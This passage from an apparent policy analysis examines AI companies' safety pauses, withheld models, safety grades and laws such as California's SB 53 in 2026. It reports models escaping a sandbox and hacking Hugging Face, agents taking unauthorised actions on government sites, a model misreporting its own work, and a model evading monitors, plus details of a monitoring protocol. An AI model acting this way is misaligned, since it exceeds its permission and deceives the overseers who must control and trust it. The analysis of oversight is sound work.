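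The money alone may not change much. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, compares it with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Spread over ten years, the maximum payment comes to about 0.85% of that revenue a year. The limits on use could matter more, because they reduce the time Meta can sell to advertisers. New Mexico, which took its own case to trial, did not join the main agreement. Its attorney general objects that the settlement lacks child protections the state had already won, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026).

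### What lawsuits and publicity could restore

The timing of these changes is better evidence of their cause than it is for most cases where companies loosened safeguards. OpenAI promised stronger protections for people in crisis on the day the Raine family sued. About a month later it introduced parental controls, which the family had asked for. Meta removed its passages about children after Reuters found them. Both companies could have acted earlier, and neither has cited new research from that time as a reason for the change.

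Some of these safeguards were new rather than restored, since Character.AI had never had an age limit on open-ended chat and ChatGPT had never had parental controls. OpenAI also worked on improving ChatGPT's replies to people in distress instead of returning to the flat refusals of 2022. In October 2025 it reported that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians on these replies and that unsatisfactory ones had fallen by 65% to 80%. If OpenAI's own figures are roughly right, the new replies are probably better for most people than a refusal.

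Commercial pressure returned quickly. That same month, seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit, Altman discussed ChatGPT's restrictions in the post that announced erotica for adults. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company could now safely relax most of those restrictions.

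Lawsuits are also an unreliable penalty, because somebody has to discover what happened. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone after he died, but many families never see such records. If only one case in ten is discovered, the penalty in the two-company example must exceed 30 instead of 3.

Publicity has led to more protections for children than for adults. Juries and newspaper readers sympathise with a 16-year-old, and a company can restrict teenagers without making its product worse for most paying customers. Parental controls do nothing for a 19-year-old in similar distress, whose safety depends much more on how the model answers.

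## Training delays and withheld models in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or postponed work on their most advanced models for safety reasons, and OpenAI cancelled a launch that was weeks away. The companies published enough dates and figures for outsiders to roughly estimate what some of these steps cost.

Some of the pressure on AI companies to slow down came from their own staff. The July letter from more than 1,200 AI company employees asking for slower development was not binding, but experienced AI researchers are scarce and can resign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, believes OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, as had its head of ethics and two other people who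 had led safety work. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on companies wanting to attract recruits, and the threat of resignations can push them in the same direction.

### The summer pauses

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed-off test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It then put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, for the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

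OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that announcement, so the finding cannot have delayed the launch by more than about four weeks. The earlier two-week pause may have added to the delay. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI also took on a continuing expense. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which lightweight detectors check every token a model produces and pass suspicious activity to AI investigators that use more computing power. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it monitors. The technology journalist Alex Heath (2026) called this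 a "substantial compute tax" and added that it does not apply to all of the company's work. If monitored work took up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would use another 4% each year, about the same share as two weeks is of a year.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI stopped the work that failed its new security rules, continued the rest, and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post that confirmed the rating.

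Anthropic promised to pause but dropped the promise before it had to act on it, so OpenAI's case is the closest thing to a real test of such a rule. The rule seems to have slowed OpenAI by a few weeks. But OpenAI itself decided what counted as enough protection and whether it had met that standard, and Axios reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework.

The delay seems to have produced better safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers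 told it to, which makes monitoring less reliable for Astra.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while running without their usual hacking safeguards for a test. The company blamed poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

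Anthropic disclosed this pause only at the end of August. In mid-August it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, and the press contrasted this with OpenAI's caution. Given the dates, Anthropic had probably already stopped some training by then. Outsiders evidently cannot tell whether a company is training a model unless the company tells them.

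A company can still benefit from a model it withholds. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding and generating data, but that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic gave up any revenue from Model 2 but could still use it to help build the next model.

### The statements of 12 September

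On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four rival companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recounts. Amodei began with an essay proposing three steps:

- Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.
- Democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of AI.
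- The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Elon Musk, whose xAI had become SpaceXAI, had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, but he replied that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

Musk and Hassabis agreed with the essay in their posts, but neither committed his company to a delay. Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That decision may have cost OpenAI money, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and OpenAI did not say how much it had hoped to raise.

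Amodei limited the slowdown from the start, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China. Anthropic's 2026 safety framework puts a similar limit on its delays.

### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions on federal websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

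Three days later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. The Journal reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe, according to the report. Saachi Jain, who had taken over as head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

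News reports differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model's release or postponed it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, report that OpenAI chose not to release the model. The Journal's account supports cancellation, since OpenAI planned to work on the safety of later, more capable models instead.

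OpenAI lost an October launch and at least some of the value of its work on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it still had its leading product, GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only 25 days earlier. The withheld model's faults would also have bothered customers, since businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work or takes unapproved steps. Withholding a model that customers loved would have been a greater sacrifice. OpenAI faced that choice in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and launched it. It later promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and it appears to have kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra.

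Public pressure may have contributed to the withdrawal, which came three days after the disclosures about government websites and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### Anthropic's five steps of 30 November

In his second essay on the subject, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, mostly on text) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research into making AI more capable. It was moving researchers to safety work, and the outside evaluators it had promised in September had begun working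 with the company.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic called its 14-day training delay an experiment and would extend it if necessary. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, whereas both of OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's own summer pause had followed accidents.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would erase nearly half its lead. The pause in releases may hurt Anthropic more, because customers can buy a rival's newer model in the meantime. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the lost revenue.

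### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) gives a median of 2 to 3 days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and says this is probably a slight underestimate.

The figure is so low because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research. Its staff can spend November and December improving their methods, and the model they start training in January will benefit from those improvements. What they lose is mainly the help that the new model would have given them if it had arrived earlier. For example, if it would make research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would cost about two and a half days of progress. (This is only an illustration. The group's model has many more parts.)

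A waiting period, by contrast, applies to each new model, so its effects add up. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. According to the group's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

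Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A product that comes out six weeks late can lose sales even if the underlying technology is only a few days behind. The forecast also leaves out anything Anthropic achieves during the delay. If Anthropic makes its model weights much harder to steal before training a more dangerous model, the delay will have been useful even if it postponed nothing. But if the forecast is roughly right, the delay does not give the world six extra weeks to prepare.

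### Publicity, regulation and the charge of doing too little

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) presented the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where readers argued about whether it was sincere. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause, and a third that Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for very little. These replies are good arguments against an outright lie, but they don't rule out a real pause that happened to come at a convenient time, which would give employees nothing to expose.

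Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut, which raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Announcing it before the sale would have made more sense if the company had wanted to use the delay to attract investors, though a cynic could say that it waited until it had their money to disclose a cost. Anthropic now has shareholders who may object to the next delay. Heath had written in August that a publicly traded company making a move like OpenAI's could expect a strong market reaction.

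David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected a political motive. On the night of the September statements, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they govern. Both companies have since done some of what he asked. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

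Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply, so his proposals do not look like an attempt to escape regulation. Still, Sacks's suspicion is not absurd, because a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. Anthropic could also benefit from a law that slows it and its rivals equally, but so could anyone who sincerely wants to end a race.

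Anthropic's strongest critics think it is doing far too little. Lifland's group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. It believes making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and points out that the company could also set an example from second place.

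One LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic with some illustrative numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic stays in front and 60% if someone else does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone. But the conclusion depends on how others respond. If a general slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, and Anthropic's stopping has a probability *q* of bringing one about, it should stop when

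60 + 35 × *q* > 80,

which means when *q* is above 57%. Few people would put it that high for a single company acting alone. Their estimate might be higher if OpenAI stopped too, or if governments were already negotiating. The disagreement is therefore largely about *q*, and about whether Anthropic would really do so much better than its rivals.

### What holds Anthropic to these steps

Anthropic is not obliged to continue any of the five measures. Amodei described them as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". By 2 December, Anthropic had not added them to its safety framework, which it describes as voluntary. None of the measures explicitly depends on what competitors do, but competition makes most of them harder to keep.

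| Step | What outsiders can check | How rivals affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed to January | Almost nothing without access to the company | The delay uses up part of any lead |
| No general release of new frontier models | Whether a model is on sale, but not how good the filters must be | Customers can buy newer models elsewhere |
| 14-day wait before capabilities research | Almost nothing without access to the company | Rivals can use their own new models at once |
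| Researchers moved to safety work | Only what Anthropic discloses | Rivals keep more people on their products |
| Embedded evaluators | What the evaluators are free to publish | Little, since they need not delay a product |

The evaluators are most useful for checking the other steps, because with an employee's access they could see whether a training run had started or a team was using a new model too early. Using evaluators may also be the easiest measure for rivals to copy. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. But if Anthropic ended the 14-day wait on day ten, an evaluator could only report it, because no one outside the company can enforce the wait.

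## Audits, laws and penalties behind the promises

If Anthropic ended its 14-day wait early, the worst it could expect is bad publicity. The same goes for breaking most of the promises AI companies have made. Outside researchers grade the companies on how well they keep their promises, and since January 2026 California can seek fines from large developers that break their own published safety rules. In June 2026, the US government showed that it can make a company withdraw a model within days, regardless of what the company has promised.

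### Scoring the White House commitments

The eight White House commitments of July 2023 ranged from testing to research on climate change, and sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether outside experts test the company's models and whether only staff who need the model weights can access them. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the test. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest with their colleagues.

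The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group.

Companies scored highest on watermarks and other marks of origin, averaging 92%, but automatic passes for companies that make no images or sound raised that average. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir counts as zero in the first figure and as 100% in the second. Most companies had published nothing that earned a point there.

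A low score may only mean that a company discloses little, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard model weights. High scores can mislead too. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming in a period that included the one-week tests of GPT-4o, because the scoring considered whether the company did such testing and for which risks, but not whether the testers had enough time. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports so that every company would control its own evidence. They also gave credit for a good step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Their scores therefore fairly measure what companies can document, but would miss most of the weakened safeguards that employees have described to journalists.

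Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments name specific goals, fit each company's business and give the public a way to check them. The White House's 2026 pact with AI developers, which is also nonbinding, does little of this. The companies promised more internal oversight and independent auditing, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that they would have to make the commitments "more specific", according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

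### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge whether a company has safeguards and how good they are. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, seven outside reviewers considered 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks and plans for controlling much more capable AI. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute then averaged the grades. The reviewers used evidence available up to 3 June, including press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

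| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Some of the four cases are clearer than others. Anthropic replaced its promise outright and Meta removed the word "Stop" from its framework, whereas OpenAI kept its duty to halt a Critical model but added a competitor clause. The index came out before that summer's pauses,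 so OpenAI got no credit for them.

The Institute grades companies on an issue it campaigns on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Companies earn credit on two of the 37 indicators for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the Institute organised. The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers agreed.

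Each of the six areas counts equally toward the total, although controlling future AI has four indicators and sharing information has ten. An indicator in the first area therefore counts, on average, two and a half times as much as one in the second. This weighting lowers the totals because the companies scored worst on controlling future AI.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their weights and let customers add the safety controls they need. That objection is reasonable for ordinary business use, but customers who want to add controls would also benefit from seeing Mistral's test results for the model, and malicious users won't add controls at all.

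The reviewers' views could easily have lowered every grade, but they explain the ranking less well. Wang and colleagues also ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three, using a different method and different judges. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because both scores favour companies that publish a lot. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are truthful.

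### California's SB 53

A company can ignore a bad grade. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is harder to ignore. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, such a company must:

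- Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must deal with catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.
- Publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new frontier model.
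- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.
- Avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

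The rule on release-day summaries deals with a problem that was common in 2025. xAI, for example, published nothing about Grok 4's risks until six weeks after releasing it. Doing the same now with a model above the computing threshold would break the law.

However, the law does not say how much risk is acceptable. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and can weaken them whenever it likes if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. A looser rule can therefore be in use for a month before the public hears of it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as trusting companies to choose their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to check what they claim.

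An earlier version of the California law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Meta took in that much every three minutes in 2025. The limit applies to each violation, and it is unclear under the law whether a 30-day breach counts once or 30 times, so a court could impose more than $1 million in total. But a company that made $20 million by launching a month early would still have $10 million left after paying the maximum for ten violations. It might worry more about a lawsuit than the fine, because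 the state's lawyers could demand internal documents.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law than the original was, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write detailed rules. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

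The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to do this. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models before release, and normally bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, but they must find another way to show that they comply.

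Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The public sees little of what companies send the office. Mistral signed the code but publishes very little about safety, which may partly explain its last place in the index.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
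| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Publicly known fines | None | Not yet in force | None |

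For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, the European maximum would be about $6 billion.

### Investigations of OpenAI

OpenAI did not have to report the biggest safety incident since SB 53 took effect, in which its models broke into Hugging Face. California concluded that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A model can therefore break into another company's computers on its own without its developer having to report it.

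Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed rather than vetoed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter 2024 bill. Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 an important first step and also want California to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

California is investigating OpenAI anyway. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was demanding information about incidents involving OpenAI's models. Attorney General Rob Bonta could still find that OpenAI broke its own framework, since the duty to follow it applies even when an incident is too small to report. But the department has spoken of compliance with California laws in general, so the case may not be based on SB 53.

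Other states are using older laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter arguing that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August, more than a month before California did. The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide also did not need a special AI law. The advantage of general laws is that a company cannot rewrite them, but lawyers must first argue about how they apply to a model that acts on its own.

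Outside checks also depend on what employees are free to share. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, the federal government or certain people inside the company, but it does not mention independent evaluators. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, in reviews of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. That may be true, and companies need to keep some secrets, but evaluators who learn only what managers approve can miss what those managers would prefer to hide.

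### Keeping promises or writing vaguer ones

A company that must follow its own rules can comply by keeping its promises or by promising less. For example, the state has a simple case against a company whose framework promises four weeks of expert testing before every release if the company stops after two. But if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, two weeks or even two days may be enough.

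OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how a company can benefit from unclear wording in its safety commitments. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for hacking ability. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

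OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it published the explanation only when it released the model whose compliance depended on it. SB 53 would have let OpenAI reword the passage before the launch and publish its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little.

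In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that might go beyond the law or differ from it. The promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, so California would have had trouble fining Anthropic if it had broken the promise in January 2026 instead of withdrawing it in February. The Attorney General could have argued that the voluntary policy was also a safety framework, because the law defines the term broadly. OpenAI also published a separate document for regulators in May 2026.

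A good argument for keeping two documents is that companies would stop publishing ambitious goals if every one could lead to a fine. Anthropic can use its voluntary policy to try out risk reports and outside reviews that no law requires. The drawback is that people judge the company by the voluntary policy, which is better known, while the state can more easily enforce the other document. California's ban on misleading statements closes part of this gap because it covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could face a penalty if it falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy.

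The law has probably made companies write more, but there is little sign that it has made them write more precisely. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. SB 53 did not cause all of the vague language, since xAI had changed "would" to "may" before Newsom signed the law.

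Regulators can counter the temptation by requiring a minimum of detail. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. New York's new office could write a rule setting the level for its own state, and the AI Office can reject a framework with too little detail. A company that sells in all three places may then find it easiest to write one document that satisfies the strictest regulator.

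### The order of June 2026

The US government acted against Anthropic's newest models before anyone had broken a promise. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department cited national security and used its export-control powers to make the company withdraw both. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

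An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to require licences, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's model has a strong reason to give that access.

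Losing its best products for 19 days almost certainly cost Anthropic more than a fine under SB 53 would have. But unless companies know how to avoid such an order, it does little to encourage any particular safeguard. Anthropic spent months improving its filters before releasing Fable 5 and still had to withdraw the model. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government would not disclose how its testing arrangement worked.

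Secrecy also makes abuse harder to rule out. That spring, the same administration had tried to cut Anthropic off from government work and military contractors, and a judge later found that it had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. No public evidence connects that dispute to the June order, and the later limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic was not the only target. Those limits also reduced the usual commercial disadvantage of being the only company to hold back, because the customers Anthropic had to turn away in June could not all switch immediately to an unrestricted new OpenAI model.
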